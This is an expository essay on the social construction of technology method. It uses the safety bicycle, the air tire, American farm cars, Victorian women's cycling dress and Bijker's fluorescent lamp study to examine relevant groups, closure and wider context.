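Cox (2018), in *Rethinking Bicycle Histories*, complains that non-academic accounts treat the bicycle's meaningful development as over once the safety bicycle became settled, though he does not think the method's founders intended this. He adds that their work has also drawn attention to the bicycle at the expense of its users and the places where they rode. The second complaint matters for the map of problems and solutions. A rider shaken by bad roads can ask for a better bicycle or better roads, and American cyclists campaigned for better roads. A map that allows only new bicycles as solutions would leave out that campaign.

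### The nineteen-year invention

Pinch and Bijker describe the invention of the safety bicycle as a process that took nineteen years, from 1879 to 1898, although it is usually dated to the mid-1880s (they mention 1884). At the beginning, people saw a wide range of bicycles and tricycles, including Lawson's rather ugly machine, which Pinch and Bijker compare to a crocodile, but nobody saw a "safety bicycle". By 1898, the term meant a low-wheeled bicycle with a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tires. After that, people took these features for granted and didn't have to specify them.

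This is a better description than a single date because it explains how someone in 1885 could own a "safety" with hardly any of the later features. But the starting point also depends partly on hindsight, since the process begins in 1879 because Lawson's Bicyclette resembled the eventual winner. If the Facile had won, a historian using the same method would probably begin with the Xtraordinary and treat the Bicyclette as a curiosity. The closing date is easier to defend because it depends on how people at the time used a word, which historians can check in catalogues and magazines.

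### Clayton's attack on the bicycle history

The bicycle is the method's best-known example, so errors in its history matter. Nick Clayton, who edited *The Boneshaker*, the magazine of the Veteran-Cycle Club, thought there were a great many. In 1999 he opened the sessions of the International Cycling History Conference in Nijmegen with a paper called "Of Bicycles, Bijker, and Bunkum". In the conference proceedings, *Cycle History 10*, Lessing, van der Plas and Ritchie describe it as a "devastatingly detailed" exposure of Bijker's historical inaccuracies and look forward to his response. They were not neutral, because they were glad that the paper had brought "special interest historians" like themselves into mainstream academic debate.

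The dispute reached the journal *Technology and Culture* in April 2002, with Clayton's article "SCOT: Does It Answer?" and Bijker and Pinch's reply, "SCOT Answers, Other Questions". Bruce Epperson, another bicycle historian, added a comment. The title of the reply suggests a defense, that the method is for questions other than the ones bicycle historians ask. The strength of that defense depends on which facts are wrong, as shown by three points on which the bicycle story is open to dispute or correction.

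Cycling historians were still arguing in 2022 about whether Harry Lawson had built a low bicycle called the Sussex Dwarf, as he claimed, and so whether he or the makers of the Rover deserved credit for the first true safety bicycle. The question is central to a history of inventors, but the answer changes the map very little. If Lawson was telling the truth, one machine moves to an earlier date, and the map still shows several groups, several problems and many rival designs.

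Women's racing matters more. Pinch and Bijker write that in the days of the Ordinary women were not supposed to mount a bicycle. That was respectable opinion, but newspapers in the 1880s regularly reported races in which professional women rode high-wheelers. Male promoters ran many of these races partly as risqué entertainment, so they are poor evidence of what most women could do. The races do show that skirts and convention, rather than lack of ability, kept women off the machine. The racers are also another group to consider, since they earned money on the Ordinary and may not have wanted a safer bicycle.

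The weight given to racing matters most, because it affects the explanation of why the safety bicycle succeeded. If the safety won because it solved the problem of falls, nervous riders are at the center of its history. But its makers also sold it on speed. In 1885 Starley and Sutton cited unnamed "experts" to advertise the Rover as the fastest cycle yet made. George Lacy Hillier, a former champion, wrote in 1911 that "the roadster of today is simply the racer of yesterday". Hillier and the makers had an interest in making these claims, but the championship records, which were not written to sell bicycles, also support them. Pinch and Bijker call sport the main use of the Ordinary, and racers are important in their account of the air tire. But a historian who gave racing its full weight would say that the safety spread partly because it was fast.

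So the method depends on the links between groups, problems and machines, but not on every date or on who built the first low-wheeler. If hardly anyone had worried about falling off the Ordinary, a whole branch of the map would lose its explanation. The founders also need at least some of their cases to be right, because their claim that different meanings lead to different designs depends on them. It would be fair to tell someone who had found a wrong date that the method answers other questions, but that reply would be much weaker against someone who had shown that a group never had the problem on the map.

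Errors also matter because a diagram full of boxes and arrows looks convincing whether or not the entries are true, and the method has no safeguard against copying them from an unreliable book. For nineteenth-century cycling, researchers can at least check the entries against plenty of contemporary sources. In 1887, a London newspaper counted 17 British journals devoted more or less entirely to cycling. The trade paid for much of this press, and a typical issue of the weekly *Wheeling* in the mid-1880s had about 20 pages of advertisements and 16 of editorial matter. The cycling press is therefore a much better source on the views of makers and club riders than on those of villagers.

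### Mistakes that spoil the map

The easiest mistake is to infer a group's problem from the solution it later accepted. Racers may have feared falling off the Ordinary, but their switch to the safety bicycle doesn't show this, because its speed is enough to explain the switch. Similarly, the fact that women took up ladies' safeties around 1890 doesn't show whether danger, clothing, convention or price had kept them off bicycles before. Evidence from before the solution was available is more useful. For example, a letter of 1882 in which a woman complains about her skirts would be better evidence of her problem than sales figures from 1892.

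The designer's problem is not necessarily everyone's. Designers leave patents and catalogues, which describe the problem as the designer saw it, or as the designer wanted a patent examiner or a customer to see it. John Keen, a professional champion who also manufactured bicycles, boasted in his 1874 catalogue that riders had made the fastest runs on record on his machines. Keen knew exactly what a racer wanted because he was one. His catalogue is excellent evidence about racers but contains almost nothing about anyone who found the machine too high to climb onto.

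The same mistake is harder to notice when groups use one name for different problems. Everyone in a city might complain about "the parking problem" with rental scooters. The company may mean that riders can't find a scooter, while blind pedestrians mean that they keep walking into parked ones. Putting more scooters on the sidewalk solves the company's problem and makes the pedestrians' worse. If the researcher writes "parking" on the map as a single problem, the company's solution will look like progress for everybody.

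Researchers also tend to drop problems that never led to a machine, since a row with an empty last column looks unfinished. These are often the problems of people whom no maker wanted as customers. It helps to write each entry as a full sentence that states who saw the problem, when, and in which document. "Riders found the Ordinary dangerous" then becomes something like "a doctor in Leeds wrote to a cycling paper in 1880 that he had given up his Ordinary after two falls". If researchers can find no such rider, they mark the entry with a question mark.

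## Telling when a dispute has ended, and for whom

By 1900, hardly anyone was still arguing about how large a bicycle's front wheel should be. Most disputes over an artifact eventually end. A researcher who has mapped the groups and their problems must also find out when the arguing stopped, what stopped it, and who remained unhappy.

Closure (the end of a dispute) and stabilization (when a group takes one form of the artifact for granted) can each happen without the other. In the late 1870s, young sportsmen took the tall wheel of the Ordinary for granted, while other people thought it too dangerous to ride. The machine had stabilized for the sportsmen, but the dispute was still open. A dispute can also end without a single winner. *Users as Agents of Technological Change* (Kline and Pinch, 1996) gives the example of jets and propeller planes, which exist side by side.

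Summaries of the bicycle story often conflate the two ideas. In Johnson's entry, *Social Construction of Technology*, a design stabilizes when the groups settle on it because it solves problems for each of them. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* similarly defines stabilization as what happens when all the groups' problems are gone. Both make it sound as if everybody was satisfied at once, which is more than Pinch and Bijker claimed in 1984.

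### Counting the words people need

Pinch and Bijker measure stabilization by the number of definitions, specifications and explanations that people attach to an artifact when they mention it, because people explain less when they take more for granted. The idea comes from Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, who noticed that scientists drop such qualifications as they come to accept a fact. At first scientists write that experiments "claim to show" that something exists, then that the experiments show it, and finally just that it exists.

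Suppose a dealer in 1886 advertises "a low bicycle with a chain to the rear wheel". Ten years later the dealer needs only "safety bicycle", and eventually only "bicycle". The number of words needed can also go up. People called the high-wheeler simply "the bicycle" until low machines became common, and then they needed the word "Ordinary" to tell the two apart.

Pinch and Bijker had a doubt about their own measure, because the number of words also depends on where the statement appears, such as in a research paper, a patent or a handbook. A patent has to specify everything, but someone writing for a club newsletter can assume that readers know what a bicycle is. Someone who compared a patent of 1885 with a newsletter of 1898 would find fewer qualifications in the newsletter even if nobody's ideas had changed. It is safer to compare statements from the same kind of source, such as the small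 advertisements in one cycling weekly from year to year.

A falling count is some evidence of stabilization but not of closure, because it covers only people who wrote about the artifact and doesn't show whether they approved of it. A villager who hated cyclists could say "bicycle" without any qualification, taking the form of the machine for granted while still wanting it off his road.

Sales figures have a similar limit. In a note, Pinch and Bijker distinguish an artifact's "social existence", its place in the minds of a group's members, from its "economic existence", which means that it has a market. The bicycle had a social existence for the villagers who threw stones at it, but sales figures don't include them.

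### The Facile and "almost absolute safety"

Pinch and Bijker describe two ways disputes close and assume there are others. In rhetorical closure, a claim or piece of evidence settles the matter for most people without convincing the specialists.

Their scientific example again involves Henry Hill, the physicist who thought that the Sun oscillated. In 1967 another physicist, Robert Dicke, reported that the Sun was slightly wider at its equator than from pole to pole. This mattered because a flattened Sun could help explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit that physicists credited Einstein's theory of gravity with explaining. By 1974, theorists had published eighteen major papers against Dicke. Hill then made a new measurement that contradicted him, and whenever the question came up, physicists cited Hill. Nobody explored the possible loopholes in his experiment. Hill may still have been right,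 since "rhetorical" describes only how the argument ended.

The example from technology is an 1880 advertisement for the Facile, a lever-driven bicycle with a smaller front wheel. The advertisers asked cyclists why they risked their "limbs and lives" on high machines when the Facile offered the same advantages with "almost absolute safety". Pinch and Bijker call this a rhetorical move, because engineers knew that the Facile was still tall and its rider still sat too far forward.

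The advertisement clearly shows a rhetorical move, but it is a poor example of closure. Pinch and Bijker cite no reader who believed it, and manufacturers were still bringing out new machines for nervous riders in 1885, so customers were presumably still nervous. The claim also had some substance. The advertised wheel measured 40 or 42 inches, about a foot less than the 54-inch wheel of a large Ordinary, so the rider had less far to fall. The advertiser told readers that high-wheelers were dangerous and tried to exempt his own, so he had no wish to end the argument about them.

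An advertisement like this is good evidence of what a manufacturer thought buyers feared. To show that it ended a dispute, a historian would need evidence from the buyers, such as Facile owners no longer discussing falls in their letters to the cycling papers.

### The air tire and the changed question

Closure by redefinition happens when people accept an artifact as solving a different problem from the one its inventor had in mind. In July 1888 John Boyd Dunlop applied for a patent on an air-filled tire, which he presented as a way to help light vehicles, such as velocipedes, invalid chairs and ambulances, over rough ground.

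Vibration was a problem for people who rode low-wheeled bicycles, or might want to, but racers on high-wheelers saw no need for a cure. There were also rival cures. In 1889 *The Engineer*, a trade journal, found that nearly every exhibitor of low rear-driven bicycles at the Stanley show had some anti-vibration device, usually a spring.

Many people thought the tire absurd. Pinch and Bijker quote a history of the bicycle in which messenger boys and factory women laugh at the "sausage tyre", but the book dates from 1970 and they cite no older source. A reviewer for *The Engineer* in 1890 had not tried the tires, but expected them to be hard to keep inflated. He had heard that they slipped on muddy roads, and thought their ugliness alone would keep them out of general use.

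Then someone fitted air tires to a racing bicycle. Spectators laughed until it outpaced every rival. Handicappers soon had to give racers on high-wheelers a considerable start against low-wheelers with air tires, and before long no serious racer would compete on anything else. Racers accepted the tire because it made them faster, not because they had come to think vibration mattered.

Pinch and Bijker conclude that closure had been reached for two groups, the sporting cyclists and the general public. They don't explain how the engineers came to accept the tire, calling that "another story". They also admit that the outcome wasn't inevitable, because people could have objected that speed wasn't the most important thing about a bicycle, or that a race track was a poor test of speed.

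The choice of test mattered a great deal, because a race could answer some objections and not others.

| Group | What they thought of the tire at first | Could a race settle the matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Racers | It cured a problem they didn't have. | Yes. They wanted speed and could see it. |
| General public | It looked ridiculous. | Only indirectly. A winning tire looks no better, though people may stop laughing at it. |
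| Engineers | It would lose air and slip in mud. | Mostly not. A short race on a prepared track tests neither. |
| Riders of low bicycles | It might stop the shaking. | No. They had to try it on the road, and makers were still selling spring frames in 1896. |
| Passengers in invalid chairs and ambulances | Unknown. Dunlop expected it to help them. | No. Pinch and Bijker don't mention them again. |

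The evidence that the dispute had ended is therefore strong for the racers, whose choice of machine anyone could observe, but weak for the general public. The people who stopped laughing were at a race meeting, which most of the public did not attend.

### Problems that drop out of the record

Klein and Kleinman summarize closure as the point at which the artifact no longer poses a problem for any relevant group. Taken strictly, this hardly ever happens to an artifact that many people use. But a researcher can easily make a dispute look closed by leaving the unhappy groups off the list. It is safer to record closure separately for each group and accept that the dispute will stay open for some of them.

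People may stop mentioning a problem because someone has solved it, or because they have given up, lost the newspaper that used to print their letters, or started to blame themselves. A cyclist who slid over on a wet road in 1900 had the trouble that the reviewer had predicted in 1890. But by then people would probably have told him to ride more carefully, and his fall would not have counted as an argument against air tires.

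The anti-car movement in the rural United States shows how misleading the silence can be. From about 1902 to 1909, many country people wanted cars off their roads. They called the car the "devil wagon". It killed their chickens and made their horses bolt, and the driver was usually a rich person from the city. Kline and Pinch report that some counties in West Virginia and Pennsylvania banned cars, that Connecticut farmers spread tire-cutting slag on a road in 1905, and that farmers near Sacramento dug ditches across several roads in 1909 and trapped thirteen cars. A few people shot at drivers. If the movement had won, the car might have remained a short-distance vehicle for cities.

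The movement faded after 1908. That summer the National Grange, a farmers' organization, resolved that the car was a permanent feature of modern life and had a right to use rural roads. Later that year Ford introduced the Model T, which was cheap, easy to repair and high enough to clear the ruts. Kline and Pinch write that such cars met the opponents' criticism. This is only partly convincing, because a cheap car with good clearance met the objections of farmers who were thinking of buying one but not those of farmers whose horses were afraid of cars.

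The bigger change was probably that many of the critics became owners. By 1920, 30 percent of farm households had a car, compared with 24 percent of other households, though 70 percent of farm households still had none.

Farm women complained early on that reckless drivers made it unsafe for them to take a horse and buggy on the road. In 1904, one in New York suggested that car owners build their own roads. In 1915, the US Department of Agriculture published a survey of the wives of more than two thousand of its crop correspondents, which included criticisms of drivers from women in seven states. The report mentions only "several communications" about the danger, so it doesn't show how common the complaint was. But a historian who followed only the ditches, the bans and the farm papers would date closure to about 1909 and miss that these women still had the problem.

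Other critics had feared that the car would destroy country churches, one-room schools and general stores. These worries disappeared too, according to Kline and Pinch, because the countryside changed as the critics had feared. Nobody had solved the problem, but once the local school was gone, people had nothing left to defend.

### How farmers reopened the car

Kline and Pinch concede that the original notion of closure was "a little too rigid", because the method dealt mainly with design and could not explain how people reopen a finished artifact by using it. By 1909 manufacturers had settled on the basic form of the car, with a large engine in front that drove the rear wheels, but farmers had already begun to treat the car as something else.

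In 1903 George Schmidt of Kansas advised readers of the *Rural New Yorker* to block up a car's rear axle and run a belt from one wheel to a corn sheller, a saw or a pump. Others drove hay balers, cider presses and washing machines in the same way, or used the car to pull a plow. In 1915 tax assessors in Maine could not decide whether one man's car was a pleasure vehicle or a piece of farm machinery. Men did nearly all of this work. Kline and Pinch found one exception, a woman farmer who pulled a hay rake with her car in 1918.

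It is hard to say how common the practice was. In an oral history project in New York, members of seven of the 23 farm families interviewed remembered it, but the sample is small and the interviews took place decades later.

When the *Rural New Yorker* asked seven manufacturers about the practice in 1906, six were firmly opposed, mainly because it could damage the engine or the differential, the set of gears that lets the two rear wheels turn at different speeds. Jacking up a single wheel strained those gears because it spun while the other stood still on the ground.

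Other companies were selling kits for taking power from a car as early as 1912, and advertisements for them multiplied in 1917, when the war had left farms short of workers and horses. A $35 kit from Minnesota took power directly from the engine's crankshaft, so the farmer didn't have to jack up the car. Kline and Pinch also counted 22 companies that sold kits for turning a car into a tractor, at prices from $97.50 to $350. A typical kit had tractor wheels, a heavy axle, a large radiator and gears that slowed the car to about three miles an hour.

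Ford at first enjoyed the publicity and printed pictures of its cars sawing wood. That changed as it moved into making its own trucks and tractors. In 1916 it told dealers they would lose their dealerships if they converted its cars into trucks, and in 1918 it warned owners that such alterations would void the warranty.

Kline and Pinch treat Ford's contracts with its dealers as another closure mechanism. A contract doesn't have to change anyone's mind. A dealer might still believe that a Model T made a perfectly good truck, but he stopped selling the parts, and a historian reading his catalog could easily mistake this for agreement. Klein and Kleinman think the original method mostly misses such differences in power.

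The tractor industry also tried persuasion and regulation. In 1918, a tractor company's advertising manager told dealers that driving a cream separator from a jacked-up car was "simply ridiculous", using rhetoric much like that of the Facile advertisement. Later that year, a trade association asked the War Industries Board, which controlled the supply of steel, to ban the manufacture of tractor conversion kits. Kline and Pinch could not establish whether the board agreed.

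They think better products did more than any of this. Manufacturers redesigned the tractor to be smaller and cheaper, and sold trucks for hauling. But the car remained by far the most popular source of mechanical power on American farms until the Second World War, largely because farm incomes were low in the 1920s and 1930s and people used what they already had. Pullford, a kit manufacturer in Illinois, aimed its Depression advertisements at farmers who owned an old car but couldn't afford a tractor, and it was still advertising in 1940. Federal loans helped more farmers buy tractors, and by the early 1950s farm people had stopped plowing and grinding grain with their cars. Closure therefore probably came earlier for prosperous farmers than for poor ones, and giving a single date in the early 1950s hides this difference.

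Users can also help to settle an artifact. *User-made Immobilities* (Kanger and Schot, 2016) sorts users in the American transition to the car into five roles: user-producers, user-legitimators, user-intermediaries, user-citizens and user-consumers. A farmer with a belt on his car's rear wheel would presumably be a user-producer. The Grange was closer to a user-legitimator when it declared that the car was here to stay.

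### Temporary closure

Humphreys proposes the term "temporary closure", partly to help explain how different technologies relate to one another. The term suits the farm car well, because what farmers thought a car was for depended on the price of a tractor. When tractors were expensive, or farmers were poor, farmers treated the car as a source of power again, although it had hardly changed. A researcher who studied only cars would have trouble explaining why their meaning changed when it did.

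Any closure might turn out to be temporary, so calling one "temporary" adds little unless the researcher can name the condition that keeps the dispute closed.

Humphreys suggests another way to measure stabilization, through what the article calls structural flexibility. The idea draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others, so that a robin seems a more typical bird than a penguin. A researcher might show people machines that depart further and further from the usual diamond frame and ask at what point they would stop calling the machine a bicycle. This would work only with living people, but unlike Pinch and Bijker's count of qualifications, it could include those who have never written about bicycles.

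### A checklist for claims of closure

Anyone who writes that a dispute ended should be able to answer four questions. The examples again use the imagined rental scooters, this time after the company has installed parking racks.

| Question | What to establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for whom? | Mark each group on the map as closed, open or unknown. | Riders and the company are satisfied. Nobody has asked blind pedestrians, so their entry is "unknown". |
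| By what means? | Find out whether someone solved the problem, declared it solved, replaced it with another problem, or stopped people from acting on it. | The racks hold most of the scooters. The company's posters say that the sidewalks are "clear". |
| On whose evidence? | Find out who recorded that the complaints had stopped, and whether the people affected could have complained to them. | Complaints fell by half, but the company accepts them only through its app, which pedestrians have no reason to install. |
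| What would reopen it? | Name the condition that keeps the dispute closed. | There are enough racks for 500 scooters, and the company wants to bring in 2,000. |

The question about evidence usually takes the most work to answer, because groups with little influence seldom have a regular place to complain. Their behavior can also provide evidence. If blind pedestrians have started taking a longer route to the station, they still have a problem, however few complaints are recorded. If they have gone back to the shorter route, the racks may have worked.

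The researcher can also ask the participants directly. The farm women's complaints of 1915 survive because a government department wrote to them about their needs, while the farm papers were recommending cars. When the participants are dead, the nearest substitute is a survey, a public inquiry or a set of oral histories in which somebody questioned people who had not come forward on their own.

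## Connecting the artifact to its wider context

At the third stage of the method, the researcher relates the artifact to its wider context. Farmers kept using old cars to power saws and washing machines through the 1930s largely because they couldn't afford tractors, so the history of the farm car has to include farm incomes and federal loans.

Pinch and Bijker cover the third stage in about a paragraph of their 1984 paper. They claim that a group's situation shapes its values, that these values shape the meanings it gives an artifact, and that these meanings shape the artifact's design. Their bicycle history supports the last claim, but they introduce the first two with the word "obviously" and give no evidence for them.

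The chain connecting the artifact to its wider context is easy to fill in for the women whom Victorian propriety kept off the Ordinary. A historian could write an equally plausible chain for almost any machine, which is a reason to test it. One way is to compare groups that met the same machine in different situations. Only women, for example, had a "dress problem" with the bicycle. Jungnickel's *Bikes and Bloomers* (2018) describes how a man could ride an Ordinary or a safety bicycle in clothes he already owned. When the Cyclists' Touring Club brought out a uniform for men in 1882, it consisted of a jacket, breeches or knickerbockers and other items that needed little adapting.

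Norms about women's dress also varied by place. The diarist Arthur Munby wrote in 1860 that in Wigan, where women wore trousers to work in the mines, a woman in trousers was "not half so odd as a woman in crinoline" (quoted in The Victorian Web's review of Don Chapman's *Wearing the Trousers*). If the norm caused the problem, women in Wigan who could afford a bicycle should have worried less than women in London about what to wear on it.

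The chain also leaves open whose values matter. Klein and Kleinman point out that Victorian manufacturers had grown up with the same ideas of propriety as their customers. The manufacturers could have built a modest bicycle for ladies without any woman asking for one. A ladies' bicycle in a catalog is therefore some evidence that the context influenced the design, but weak evidence that women did.

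### Two directions of influence

A sentence such as "cycling was bound up with dress reform" could mean that the context shaped what women saw as a problem, or that women's problem changed the context. To support the first claim, a historian has to show that a social norm already existed and that women's complaints arose from it. The second requires evidence that the norm later changed and that the complaints contributed to the change.

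The three-link chain runs only from the context to the design. Earlier in the 1984 paper, Pinch and Bijker allow for the opposite direction when they mention judicial and moral solutions, such as a change in attitudes toward women in trousers. A woman whose skirt caught in the wheel could buy a different skirt without changing the norm. A court ruling on what she was allowed to wear, or wider acceptance of women in trousers, would have changed the context. Pinch and Bijker do not say that cyclists achieved this.

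Some cyclists did change their surroundings, but they were people who already had the authorities' attention. Klein and Kleinman cite the historian John Woodforde, who found that highway authorities began to take complaints about bad roads seriously once magistrates, coroners and police officials were riding bicycles.

### Did cycling change what women could wear?

The campaign for more practical women's clothing was much older than the safety bicycle, so cycling can't have started it. Jungnickel dates the dress reform movement to the 1830s. In 1851 Caroline Dexter began lecturing around Britain in bloomers, loose trousers named after the American reformer Amelia Bloomer. Dexter drew about 4,000 people in Glasgow, but had to escape from one London hall in disguise. Reformers founded the Rational Dress Society in 1881, four years before the Rover went on sale. They objected that long skirts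 soaked up rain, dragged in the dirt and could catch fire from a dropped match.

Cycling could have helped change attitudes to dress. According to *Bikes and Bloomers*, it took place in public and made the faults of ordinary dress more obvious than any other activity did. The reviewer for The Victorian Web goes further and writes that the public's attitudes really began to change only with the safety bicycle.

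The evidence from the 1890s does not fit this very well. An 1896 fashion plate in *The Queen* still showed huge sleeves and a sweeping skirt, and in May 1899 the Prime Minister, Lord Salisbury, publicly mocked women who wore knickerbockers. Kitty Buckman, a keen 23-year-old cyclist, wrote in 1897 that riding through the London suburbs took "nerves of iron" because of the shouting. She wasn't surprised that so many women had given up the reformers' "rational dress" and gone back to skirts. Two other women told the *Daily Mail* that people abused them and threw caps at them even though they rode in ordinary clothes. At least some of the hostility was toward women on bicycles, whatever they wore.

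Women cyclists disagreed about rational dress. The *Round and About* column in *The Wheelwoman and Society Cycling News* reported that the Catford Ladies' Cycle Club required new members to promise not to wear it on club runs. The same column mentioned a mixed club in the west of England that encouraged it, because its male members thought skirts hindered riders uphill and endangered them downhill. A historian who credits "women cyclists" with changing the norm has to account for the Catford club's rule.

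Many riders worked around the norm. According to the British Newspaper Archive, public ridicule kept most women out of full rational dress, and cyclists often chose divided skirts, or shorter skirts with breeches underneath. Others bought or made clothes that changed shape. In 1895 Alice Bygrave, a dressmaker from Brixton, patented a skirt with a pulley system hidden in its front and rear seams that let the rider raise it to cycle and lower it afterwards. Women filed well over a third of the cycle-wear patents of the period.

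In *The ingenious cyclewear Victorian women invented to navigate social mores*, Jungnickel links this deliberate concealment to the fact that nobody has yet found one of these garments in a museum. Concealment also limited the skirts' effect on public opinion, because a passer-by who didn't notice the pulleys had no reason to think differently about trousers. The skirts may have accustomed people to seeing women on bicycles, but that was a different norm.

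Lady Harberton, who led the Rational Dress Society, tried a judicial solution. In 1898 she asked for service at the Hautboy Hotel in Ockham while wearing knickerbockers. The landlady refused to let her into the coffee room and offered her the bar parlour, where, according to the Daily News, men were smoking in their shirtsleeves. The Cyclists' Touring Club took the case to court in 1899 and lost. The Times reported that the chairman told the jury that an innkeeper could not refuse a traveler food because of the shape of her dress. The jury only had to decide whether the bar parlour was a decent and proper room for lunch.

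In *Women's cycling fashion from the 1870s onwards*, Hanlon writes that the case made major headlines that "paved the way" for women's cycling. Hanlon is the historian of Cycling UK, as the club that brought the case is now called. The case did make headlines, but their effect is harder to establish. It would help to know whether innkeepers admitted more women in knickerbockers after 1899 than before.

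France provides the clearest link between cycling and a rule about dress. An order of 1800 required women to get permission from the Paris police to dress as men. According to a bill in the French Senate to repeal it, circulars of 1892 and 1909 allowed women to wear trousers if they were holding the handlebars of a bicycle or the reins of a horse. UPI (2011) dates the exception for horses to 1892 and the one for bicycles to 1909. Sewing machines and votes for women cannot explain an exception for bicycles, so cycling must have influenced the rule. But the exception was very narrow, since it applied only while a woman was holding the handlebars. If UPI's dates are right, it also came more than a decade after the cycling craze, when French women may have been wearing trousers on bicycles for years without police permission.

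On this evidence, English cyclists publicized a campaign that was already under way, and they had not won it by 1899. The dates alone can't show whether cycling sped the campaign up, because several other changes happened in the same years. Sewing machines became much more popular in the 1890s, paper patterns circulated more widely, and women took up other sports and were campaigning for education, equal pay and the vote.

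### Technological frames

The 1984 chain does not explain how a group's values come to shape a design. Bijker later filled part of this gap with the concept of the technological frame, which includes a group's goals, theories and practices, as well as its tests, its tacit skills and the existing artifacts it treats as models. Bijker stresses that no single person owns a frame and that it lasts only as long as people keep acting on it. A frame makes some solutions easy to think of and others unlikely to occur to the group.

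People belong to a frame to different degrees, which Bijker calls their degree of inclusion. Someone with high inclusion thinks about the artifact mostly in the frame's terms, while someone with low inclusion may know the terms but is less committed to them. Inclusion is different from influence. A sales manager with low inclusion in the engineers' frame can still get a product canceled, while a junior engineer with high inclusion can have no say.

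Bijker also distinguishes three situations. When no frame dominates, as in the early years of the bicycle, many designs appear, some of them radical. When one frame dominates, improvements tend to be conventional, as with celluloid, an early plastic. When two established groups have competing frames, they look for a design that protects the interests of both.

### The fluorescent lamp

Bijker's example of two competing frames is the American fluorescent lamp, which he studied in a chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992). One group was the "Mazda companies", General Electric and Westinghouse, named after a trademark for ordinary incandescent bulbs. Through its patent licenses, General Electric controlled about 90 percent of the market for these bulbs. The other group was the utilities, the private companies that generated and sold electricity. The two groups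 depended on each other. The utilities promoted Mazda lamps and often replaced customers' bulbs with stronger ones free of charge, and the lamp makers helped the utilities sell more electricity.

General Electric and Westinghouse released the fluorescent lamp on April 21, 1938, as a source of colored light. Organizers of the upcoming New York World's Fair wanted colored lighting, and the companies feared that a rival's neon tubes would get the business. Utility managers saw no threat in the lamp because they considered it a specialty product for shop windows and theaters.

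Within six months, advertisements were promising "amazing efficiency" and "indoor daylight at last". The utilities saw an efficient white lamp for general lighting as a different product, because it could reduce how much electricity people bought. One utility executive said that his lighting salesmen had better get ready to clean streets. In July 1939 someone at Westinghouse calculated who would receive each dollar a customer spent on lighting.

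| Recipient | Incandescent lighting | Fluorescent lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Electric utility | 80 cents | 44 cents |
| Contractor | 10 cents | 12 cents |
| Equipment suppliers | 6 cents | 20 cents |
| Lamp suppliers | 4 cents | 24 cents |

The utilities wanted the fluorescent lamp to remain a colored light. The Mazda companies wanted to sell it for general lighting, but they needed the utilities' help promoting it. The Mazda companies were also losing ground to Hygrade Sylvania, a smaller company that had about 5.5 percent of the incandescent market but soon had 20 percent of the fluorescent market.

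On April 24 and 25, 1939, representatives of both groups met at Nela Park, General Electric's lamp headquarters in Cleveland, for what the utility men called "the fluorescent council of war". They agreed not to emphasize fluorescent lamps for general lighting until suitable equipment could provide 50 to 100 footcandles. A footcandle is roughly the light that one candle casts on a surface a foot away, and incandescent installations at the time averaged about 15. Bijker calls the result a third artifact, the "high-intensity" lamp, which the two groups designed at the meeting before it was on sale.

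The utilities liked it because brighter lighting could offset the savings from more efficient lamps. Suppose a fluorescent lamp gives three times as much light per watt as an incandescent one. An office that switches to fluorescent lamps and stays at 15 footcandles then needs only a third of the electricity. At 50 footcandles, it needs about 11 percent more than before the switch, and at 100 footcandles more than twice as much.

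General Electric then instructed its staff not to present the lamp as a way to reduce lighting costs, and Westinghouse promised to oppose its use "to reduce wattages". When a utility executive complained about a World's Fair display that compared a fluorescent and an incandescent lamp of equal wattage, General Electric withdrew it. Two days after the conference, a laboratory owned by the utilities supplied the theory in a note arguing that human eyes had evolved in bright daylight, so people would not be satisfied with dim light of daylight color. A later report put the natural level above 100 footcandles. General Electric eventually released higher-wattage lamps that suited the policy.

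In this case a group's problem did change the context. The utilities succeeded within a few years, while women cyclists had struggled to do the same. The bright lighting levels became the accepted standard, and Bijker writes that after 1974 people could remove up to half of the tubes in some offices without making working conditions worse.

Bijker's lamp study uses the frames to explain the form of the compromise. The utilities saw themselves as educators who taught the public a "Science of Seeing", so they treated the threat to their sales as a matter for advertising and instruction when they could have demanded a research program for brighter lamps. The frames explain this choice fairly well, but a simpler explanation is that the companies could change an advertisement at once, while a new lamp took time.

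Bijker uses degrees of inclusion to explain why some people went against the agreement. General Electric's own supply company undermined it by publishing a catalog that priced light fixtures without shields and warned that a shield would cut the light by 30 percent. Bijker attributes this to the salesmen's low inclusion in the new frame, but the supply company cited competition from Hygrade Sylvania, which seems a sufficient reason. The concept works better for Carl Bremicker, a utility executive who rejected the agreement and had not been at Nela Park. His absence is evidence of low inclusion independent of his dissent, so the explanation isn't circular.

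### Who was missing from Nela Park

Nobody at the conference represented the people who would pay for the light. Bijker lists customers as a relevant group but says they have no direct voice in his story. He suggests looking for evidence of customers' views in market research by the utilities and lamp makers and in the popular technical press.

The study does correct one omission. Bijker withdraws his 1984 remark about women and fluorescent lamps because he has since found a 1940 statement by a Westinghouse manager that the success of fluorescent lighting in the home would "depend directly upon the housewife". The manager's opinion persuaded Bijker that women were relevant, but it contains nothing about what housewives wanted.

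Bijker's account includes little from homeowners, partly because of his sources. He relied mainly on the record of a 1942 Senate committee hearing, in which a government antitrust attorney presented letters and minutes from the companies. The record is excellent on executives because the attorney was trying to show what they had agreed among themselves.

### Why some groups have more say

Bijker describes what each group wanted. Winner had complained that constructivists ignored the deeper causes of technical choices, and Klein and Kleinman try to supply some by explaining why certain groups get what they want. In their view, society has formal and informal "rules of play" that give some people more resources and opportunities than others before any dispute over an artifact begins.

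These rules affect whether a group forms at all. Thousands of people who share a complaint may be unable to organize, because each has little at stake and doesn't know the others, while a few large firms with a great deal at stake can organize much more easily. Klein and Kleinman think this may explain the lamp better than technological frames do. A few companies met in a room they controlled access to, while their customers were scattered across the country and could only decide whether to buy.

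Groups that take part in negotiating a design may still depend on one another. An organization that controls something another group needs can make that group accept a design it dislikes. The lamp makers gave way at Nela Park partly because they could not promote lighting without the utilities. Similarly, a manufacturer could threaten to stop sponsoring racers who refused a new bicycle.

Klein and Kleinman list four kinds of resource that help a group influence a design. The first is money. They note that early bicycle makers could experiment because wealthy people were interested. The second is political resources, which allow a group to influence policy. The third is cultural resources, ideas that most people take for granted, such as Victorian propriety, which anyone who wanted to keep women off bicycles could invoke. Fourth, a group can gain from linking a new device to an older one that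 people like.

The founders partly accepted this criticism. Klein and Kleinman quote Pinch, who admitted in 1996 that critics who said the method neglected power "have a point". He blamed the early focus on design and said the approach didn't have to be limited in this way.

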